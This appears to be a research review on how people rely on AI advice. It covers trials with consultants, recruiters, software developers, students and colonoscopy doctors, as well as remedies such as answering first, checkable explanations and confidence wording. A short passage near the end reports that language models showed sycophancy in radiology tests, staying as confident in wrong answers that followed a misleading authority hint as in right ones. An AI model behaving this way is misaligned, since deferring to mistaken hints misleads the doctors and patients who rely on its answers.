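However, the consultants could have checked GPT-4's advice against the interview notes, and they had good reason to, since their results could affect their bonuses. They also gained little from the 7 to 12 minutes they saved, because BCG's performance reviews don't reward finishing early. The experiment is therefore good evidence that skilled professionals accept convincing mistakes they could have caught. But we can't conclude much from it about whether GPT-4 made consultants' work worse overall, because that depends on how often they meet cases like this one. Dell'Acqua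 and colleagues think the persuasiveness of generative AI adds to the risk, and cite research on it by Randazzo and colleagues (2025).

### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

AI might also make decisions worse by being too accurate. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, sets out a theory of how. Suppose a recruiter can always reach the right decision by reading an application closely, but thinks this is worth the effort only if her risk of error would otherwise be above 10%. If an AI leaves her 80% sure, she reads closely and is always right. If a better AI leaves her 95% sure, she skips the close reading and is wrong 5% of the time.

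To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters. Each decided whether to interview 44 candidates for a software job, judging only their ability in mathematics. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so Dell'Acqua knew who was good at mathematics. Some recruiters had no AI. The others received recommendations that were right about 75%, 85% or more than 99% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs were. The 75% and 85% recommendations came from predictive models, and the most accurate ones used the real test scores. The table covers the final 32 applications, after a practice period.

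| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Score that also counts confidence (out of 10) | 7.1 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.8 |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters whose AI was 75% accurate did better than those whose AI was 85% accurate because they stayed more alert. The recruiters with the less accurate AI did spend much longer on each application. But those with the more accurate AI spent about as long as recruiters with no AI, so the less accurate AI seems to have made people work harder, rather than the more accurate one making them less attentive.

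The difference in performance is also less clear than the difference in effort. The two groups made correct decisions about equally often (p = 0.5). The 75% group did better only on the score that rewards confidence in correct decisions and penalizes it in wrong ones, and even that difference is borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* nevertheless calls the results "clear and striking". The table shows no loss for recruiters with the better AI compared with those with no AI, although Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the BCG experiment, has written that they made worse decisions.

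Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures, that the recruiters relied on the AI too little. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85%-accurate AI would have been right 85% of the time, rather than 74%.

Dell'Acqua estimates that following the 85% AI more often lowered performance. He calculated this by comparing the 85% group with the 75% group and attributing the whole difference in their scores to how often they followed the advice. The groups also received advice of different quality and spent different amounts of time on each application, so the estimate can't show what would have happened if a recruiter had followed the same AI more closely.

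Collins is right about correct decisions. Recruiters followed about 74% of the recommendations from the 85% accurate AI, and 74% of their decisions were correct. For both figures to hold, they must have fixed about 8 of the AI's mistakes in every 100 applications and replaced about 18 of its correct answers with wrong ones. (These numbers are rough. The same calculation for the 75% accurate AI implies, implausibly, that recruiters caught nearly all its mistakes.) Simpler evidence comes from the recruiters with the 99% accurate AI, who knew that its recommendations were almost always right but still overrode enough of them to score only 85%.

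The theory assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort will find the right answer. That was roughly true of the consultants, most of whom solved the Kleding case without AI. But the recruiters were right only 72% of the time without AI, so they could not reliably catch the AI's mistakes by reading more closely.

Collins also doubts that a repeat of the experiment would find the same accuracy result. The recruiters' instructions differed in wording as well as in the percentages. For example, they described the 85% AI as having performed "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as having performed "well" with "some mistakes". Either the wording or the numbers could have influenced how hard people worked. Collins is more confident about the effect on time and effort.

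### Advice that people have to choose from

Good advice can also do harm if it suits some people's circumstances and not others'. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis, Clarke and colleagues randomly chose some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya to get access to a business assistant built on GPT-4, then tracked revenues and profits. They found no clear effect on average, but they estimate that businesses that had been doing well gained just over 15%, while those that had been doing badly did about 8% worse.

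The two kinds of owners asked the AI similar questions and got similar advice. The gap came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. In customer support and writing, by contrast, the weakest workers gained most. A support worker can send a suggested reply as it stands, but a shop owner has to work out which suggestions suit her shop. Cutting prices, for instance, might attract new customers to one shop and only reduce the income of another.

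The 8% loss comes from only part of the sample, so it is less reliable than a result for the whole sample and needs more evidence before anyone treats it as established. But it is a reason not to assume that AI advice will help less skilled people just because AI-written text does.

### Developers who felt faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) measured how AI affected the time people took to do their work, rather than the quality of their decisions as in the experiments above. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. When AI was allowed,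 most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in the first half of 2025.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts predicted even larger savings, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

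Screen recordings show that with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to the code they accepted. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had built up over years on the project. Better or more extensive work doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the code they submitted was of similar quality with and without AI, and developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less.

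The developers could choose not to use AI even on tasks where it was allowed. If they had known when it would slow them down, they could have avoided it on those tasks and lost no time on average. Judging from the recordings, they used it on about five out of six of the tasks where it was allowed, so the 19% slowdown reflects their choices about when to use AI as well as the AI's limits.

The study had only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%). The result also applies to people who know a large, old project very well. Becker and colleagues say the same tools might save a lot of time on new projects or on code a developer hasn't seen before. That may be one reason the company experiments with GitHub Copilot found gains, though those experiments counted completed tasks rather than hours.

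### Why they misjudged it

The developers were reasonably good at estimating time in general. Their forecasts for each task correlated fairly well with the time it took (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it). The figures that contradict their impression also came from hours they recorded themselves.

The developers had no comparison to judge by, because each did a task only once, either with AI or without it, and never found out how long it would have taken the other way. A developer could easily remember AI writing a difficult function in seconds, but when AI slowed her down on another task, she couldn't see how much sooner she would have finished without it. Some developers also said that working with AI took less effort, which they could easily have mistaken for working faster.

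Health workers in the Nigerian clinics also thought that AI advice had helped them far more than the physicians' ratings suggest.

### The follow-up trial

METR, which ran the developer trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February.

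| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The estimates now favour AI, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI would help most. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

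Holding back tasks in this way can hide a large benefit. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. If AI makes no difference to six and cuts the other four to two hours each, it reduces her total from 100 hours to 68, a saving of 32%. But if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no saving.

The data had other problems. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers ran an agent on one task while working on another, which made it hard for them to say how long each had taken. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the tools improved. METR still thinks it likely that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, partly because of conversations with the participants. That is reasonable, but the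 original trial is a reason to be careful with what developers say about their own speed.

### Faster at what?

People's estimates of their own gains from AI have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, many of them software engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times across several versions of the question.

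A person can truthfully report a large speedup from AI and a smaller gain in value. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. She worked ten times as fast, but without AI she would not have built the chart, because it wasn't worth ten hours to her. Her real gain is the value of the chart minus the value of what else she could have done in that hour. The same problem affects estimates based on records of what people did. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven of its own staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code, and treats these figures as a loose upper limit on their true gain.

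The survey can't show how far people overestimate their gains in value, because nobody measured what the respondents produced without AI. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI. Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the developers in the original trial were losing time with it. The respondents may have been right, since they were different people doing different work.

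METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more realistic, or they may have overcorrected. METR also examined seven respondents who had said, on at least two questions, that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR suspected that this respondent's output had grown much more in volume than in value.

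## Does working with AI build skill or weaken it?

People who let an AI do a task for them usually learn less than people who do it themselves. In two experiments, school students and software developers who had used a chatbot did worse on a later test without it. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did about as well as those who had practised alone. Whether AI weakens skills that experienced people already have is much less certain. The main evidence comes from Polish doctors, who found fewer bowel growths without AI after they had started using it than before, but the drop has other plausible explanations.

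Skill matters for reliance because people need it to notice when advice is wrong. The doctor whose AI was right about 80 of 100 X-rays could get at most 92 right, because there were 12 that only she read correctly. If she lost the ability to read half of those 12, she would get at most 86 right, even if she always knew whom to believe. Deferring to the AI more often would then be sensible, so her reliance could be entirely appropriate while her patients got worse care. If she learned from the AI instead, she could catch more of its mistakes.

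### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students. The trial ran in about fifty classes in Turkey in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions per class, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students practised without AI, with a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or with a tutoring version that gave hints without revealing the answer. All then took a test without AI.

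| Compared with students without AI | Practice problems | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Tutoring version | 127% better | about the same |

These are relative changes, so a student who would have scored 50 on the test after practising alone would score about 42 after practising with the ordinary chatbot. Bastani and colleagues found that students had used this chatbot as a "crutch".

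The tutoring version avoided most of the harm but didn't produce extra learning. Its users more than doubled their practice scores, yet KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that they did no better on the test than students who had practised on their own. Practice scores alone would have been a very misleading measure of how much both groups had learned. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI, including high achievers, were also too optimistic about their learning.

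### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar experiment with 52 software developers. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

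In *Is AI ruining our skills?*, Lenharo (2026) reports that developers who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had not. The AI users were not significantly faster, but all 26 of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 developers without AI did not.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a developer most needs to check an AI's work. The median developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors themselves.

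They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the developers with AI by how they had used it.

| How the developer used the AI | Developers | Quiz score | Minutes on tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
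| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 developers in the top three rows averaged about 69%, close to the 67% for developers without AI, so they seem to have lost nothing and gained little by using it. The other 12 AI users averaged about 33%.

The developers chose how to use the AI, so these results don't establish that asking for explanations protects learning. Someone who already understands this kind of programming can ask good questions about concepts, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Developers who are lost will keep asking the AI to fix things, which could explain why those in the bottom row were the slowest and scored the lowest. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference.

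The developers also had little reason to learn Trio. They earned a flat fee, were told to finish as fast as possible, and would not need the library in their jobs. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. A study by Barcaui (2025) suggests that such gaps can last. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reports that Barcaui had 120 people study with or without a chatbot, and that the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

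There are signs of the same pattern outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper that FutureEd describes, used an online learning platform's records of mathematics students. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve, Fan reports. They then did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered and better on unsupervised ones. It is hard to explain that difference without AI. The evidence from competitive programming is less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that newer cohorts of programmers practise differently from older ones, but does not establish that AI is the cause.

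### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Students and developers in these experiments failed to gain a skill. This differs from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already have, usually because a machine has taken over the work that kept them in practice.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether 19 doctors at four Polish centres lost skill after being exposed to AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention. In late 2021 the centres introduced predictive AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others.

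The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, because all 19 doctors used the AI. Without a comparison group, the researchers could not separate the AI's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

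Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

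The results with the AI switched on are a further reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about 8 points on average. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that those trials exaggerated the benefit because AI had already deskilled the doctors in the comparison groups. A simpler explanation is that the later patients in Poland had fewer adenomas to find. Chance could also explain the drop from 28.4%.

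Luck may have contributed in another way. The two centres with the highest initial rates had the largest drops, one of them from 39.7% to about 27.6%. Some of that fall would be expected if the centre had had an unusually good three months before.

Even if AI caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had practised for 27.6 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like within three months. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when the AI was off. Doctors could presumably reverse a drop in effort faster than a loss of skill. Accountants in a 2018 study that Lenharo describes are a better example of lost knowledge. They had used an automated (non-AI) system for more than a decade, and when it was taken away they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

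Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor with AI may spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They don't consider this harmful as long as hospitals maintain the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. This is a reasonable description of work with the AI on, but it doesn't help patients whose doctor is working without it. Another letter, by Levartovsky and Kopylov, points out that the detection rate leaves out sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can be hard to spot, so the true loss could be larger. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that this was possible. They described their study as a source of hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

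### Later evidence from colonoscopy

A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. The study analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% got better at finding adenomas without AI. The others neither improved nor got worse.

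This study has no group of doctors who never used AI either, so experienced doctors might have improved over three years anyway, and AI might have slowed their improvement. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* acknowledges that the research team included developers of the AI. It wrongly says that the Polish decline was concentrated among less experienced doctors, but all the doctors in that study were experienced.

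A letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), interprets the Japanese data less favourably. In the rooms without AI, doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. But for that to explain the whole difference, doctors with AI would have had to miss more than half of the cancers they would otherwise have found. It seems more likely that sicker patients ended up in the rooms without AI despite the matching. That would make comparisons between the rooms unreliable, though it matters less for the trend over time within the rooms without AI.

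*AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) compared US veterans' hospitals that received AI with those that did not. The detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the rise wasn't due to some national change. But they measured detection with AI available, so the result doesn't show how the doctors would do if the AI were taken away.

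Other medical fields have even less evidence. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers radiology, but it relies only on the Polish study to assess lost skill and calls the finding a "signal" that needs further testing.

### When AI teaches

Some people do learn from AI. In an experiment described in *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who trained with predictive AI scored 52 on average afterwards, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The gap between AI and studying alone is large, but the sample is too small to show that AI teaches as well as an expert.

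Training with AI has had mixed results for medical students. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* describes one study in which it improved their ability to spot hip fractures, and another in which it made no significant difference to how well they read chest X-rays. Students in the hip-fracture study practised on 100 cases, compared with only 15 in the chest X-ray study. The chest X-ray AI was also less accurate, since it had to detect many findings instead of one.

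Language models can teach too. Fan describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people took supervised tests without AI. Those who had earlier had access to an AI assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 people practise responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. Customer-support workers who followed an AI's suggestions also seemed to keep some of their extra speed when the AI failed.

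### What seems to separate the two

The most promising explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves. This fits the Turkish trial, where hints did less harm than answers, and the trial by Kumar and colleagues, where the AI commented on people's own attempts. It also fits trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, in which using AI made people perform worse later without it, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints.

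Fan considers this a strong candidate but not an established cause. Three of the experiments she reviews randomly assigned the kind of help people received. None could assign how much thinking they did, and a student can read hints as passively as answers. More effort for the learner isn't always better, either. In a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026), students who got only questions to reflect on were less likely to revise their work than those told what to change. (Revising a draft is not the same as learning, of course.)

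Weaker evidence suggests that getting reasons along with answers helps build skill. In the trial by Contractor and Reyes, the people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text lost their advantage once they no longer had the assistant. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern, but only five of their developers combined generated code with explanations. In both experiments people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for reasons may just have been keener to learn.

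The advice to keep practising without AI has the least direct support, though it seems obvious. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The Japanese doctors had AI in half of their rooms, and their rate did not fall. Either regular practice was not enough to protect the Polish doctors' skills, or something other than deskilling caused their decline. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to different amounts of work without AI and then test them all unaided.

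## Which changes to training, display or workflow improve reliance?

Several well-known remedies help people reject an AI's wrong advice but also lead them to reject some of its right advice, so these remedies improve decisions only where the AI is wrong fairly often. Making advice easier to check looks more promising. In one experiment, clickable sources led people to rely more on a language model's right answers and less on its wrong ones.

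### Traffic lights for a chatbot's advice

After finding that planted errors misled trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested a warning system in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They gave six vignettes to 72 physicians, all trained in using language models. Each vignette came with an optional recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, and the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three. When physicians in a randomly chosen group opened a recommendation, they also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a confidence rating for that case, which averaged the ratings of three language models from different families.

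According to the trial's registration, the case rating came with a coloured light. The light was red if confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at or above that level but below 100%, and green if it was 100%. Even a green light came with a standard caution.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That figure averages results for sound and altered recommendations, so it doesn't show which mistakes the signals prevented. If the signals raised scores by 20 points on altered recommendations and lowered them by 5 on sound ones, the average gain would be 7.5 points, but with an AI that was wrong in one case in ten, they would lower the average score by 2.5 points. Gains of 10 points on altered recommendations and 5 on sound ones would also average 7.5 points, but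 those signals would help however often the AI was wrong.

The signals may also work less well on mistakes that an AI makes on its own. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had a good chance of disagreeing with them. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes as each other, and the light could then be green for a wrong recommendation.

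### Training

In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, all the physicians had taken the same 20-hour course and only their access to GPT-4o differed. The trial therefore can't establish the paper's conclusion that doctors have a critical need for AI education.

The experiment with Boston Consulting Group randomly assigned consultants who had GPT-4 to take a short lesson or no lesson. Those who took it did no better on the misleading case than those who didn't. Longer courses haven't had a comparable randomised test. Planted errors still misled some physicians who had taken the 20-hour course, but they might have done even worse without the course.

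Medical schools are starting to teach students about these risks anyway. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot. It also notes that such teaching has had little evaluation. A good test would randomly assign the training, then give everyone a mix of right and wrong AI advice.

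### Who answers first

A doctor who sees the AI's answer before forming her own may look for reasons to agree with it. One remedy is to make her commit to an answer first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. An AI flagged the findings it rated as likely. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, while the other eight saw them only after recording their own answers.

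Those who answered first revised only about 5% of the answers on which they and the AI disagreed. Their final answers agreed with the AI less often than the other group's, both when it was right and when it was wrong. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least, so the answer key is most reliable for them.

| | Saw the AI first | Answered first |
| --- | --- | --- |
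| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

These differences are small compared with their margins of error. If they are real, answering first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. Across all findings, the AI was wrong about 6% of the time. Accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI first and 90% for those who answered first. Answering first didn't take longer on average.

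The order also mattered less for findings that needed immediate care, where a mistake would have been dangerous. For less urgent findings, radiologists who saw the AI first confirmed 76% of its flags, compared with 65% for those who had answered first. For urgent findings, the two groups confirmed about equal shares (67% and 65%). Perhaps the radiologists looked more carefully at urgent findings whatever the AI had flagged.

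With a language model, seeing the AI's answer before giving one's own may be slightly better than answering first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians the cases from Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial. The physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 that was instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs and list the points of agreement and disagreement. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. This 3-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

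This was a weak test of over-reliance. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the physicians saw little bad advice, and whichever order produced more agreement with the AI was likely to score higher. Everett and colleagues also report that both groups beat physicians without AI, who scored 75%, but the 75% comes from the first answers of the group that later saw the AI. Those physicians might have tried less hard because they knew they could revise, though there is little sign of this, since physicians without AI had a median score of 74% on the same cases in the trial by Goh and colleagues.

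A more serious problem with asking the AI second was that it tended to repeat the doctor's ideas. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI was instructed to disregard these answers, but in a sample of these cases its list still included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first. A doctor who doesn't know this could take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. Hospitals could avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer before it sees the doctor's, as Bentegeac and colleagues did in their kidney trial.

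### Making people think harder

Asking for an answer first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a change to a task that interrupts quick judgements and makes people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of these functions with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave suggestions with explanations, and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

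The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an approximate calculation from the first two.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, people followed it 48% of the time with forcing and 64% without it. But people with forcing also seem to have rejected more good suggestions, so their overall accuracy barely changed. By these figures, forcing would do more harm than good if the AI was wrong less than about a fifth of the time. Even with forcing, people did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

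The three forcing designs did about equally well. Participants found them more complex than the ordinary displays, though they didn't clearly like them less.

Some participants who saw the suggestions immediately also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was low. This made no detectable difference to their decisions, which is a reason for some caution about the traffic lights, although Qazi's physicians had far more training and got their confidence ratings from other models.

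### Advice that is easy to check

Explanations seem to reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, through five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as directions such as "left, up, right". Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

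In small mazes, highlighting the route made no difference, because people could easily find the exit themselves. In the largest mazes, people who saw the highlighted route accepted fewer wrong exits. They were also more accurate overall, so they weren't just rejecting more advice. Written directions, which took much more effort to follow, were no better than no explanation.

Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the mistakes obvious by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They seem to have weighed the effort of checking against the possible gain, which fits the veterinary radiologists' apparent care with urgent findings.

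The image explanations tested by Jabbour and colleagues did little to protect clinicians from a biased model, possibly because they were hard to check. A highlighted patch on an X-ray doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right, so the doctor still has to interpret the image. Few explanations at work are as easy to check as a path drawn through a maze, where any line that crosses a wall must be wrong.

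A language model's explanations can persuade people even when they are hard to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, including wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. A source lets people check an answer against something the model didn't write. It should help much less if people don't open it or can't understand it, and a busy doctor may not have time to read a journal article for every suggestion.

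### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

People rely much more on answers that sound sure. In an experiment in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% that began "I am certain it's". This would help if language models sounded sure only when they were likely to be right.

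In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that the wording conveys much less about whether an answer is right than the model's own confidence does. They ran experiments with 301 people in the US and three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o). They calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. Participants read the model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

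For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, while participants' confidence was higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Participants also generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

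In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of how confident the model was. When the researchers looked only at responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the model's true accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might learn to pay more attention to such a model's expressions of uncertainty, or they might get used to them and stop noticing.

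However well a model's confidence is worded, it helps people spot wrong answers only if it tends to be lower for those answers. A model that is right 75% of the time and always states 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to reject. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews tests in which models' confidence was higher for a right answer than a wrong one about 70% to 85% of the time. In one of its examples, a model must discard more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Out of 100 answers, that would leave at most 37 right ones and about two wrong ones.

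A model's confidence can also fail to signal errors when the prompt is misleading. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports that when a prompt contained a misleading hint attributed to an authority, models were on average about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The same might happen when a doctor types in her own mistaken diagnosis.

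People can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one. Steyvers and colleagues also asked participants to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's response. Matching the response's wording to the model's confidence did not make participants' answers more accurate. The questions were hard, and most participants knew little about the subjects. When participants overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

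## Is it better to divide cases between people and AI?

Dividing cases is often better when the AI gives reliable probabilities and does better on average than the people it advises. Researchers in radiology and fact-checking worked out that the AI should decide the cases it is confident about and people should decide most of the rest. They have tested this directly only in fact-checking. A large Swedish trial of breast screening got good results with a more cautious version, in which at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

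### Why advice so often falls short

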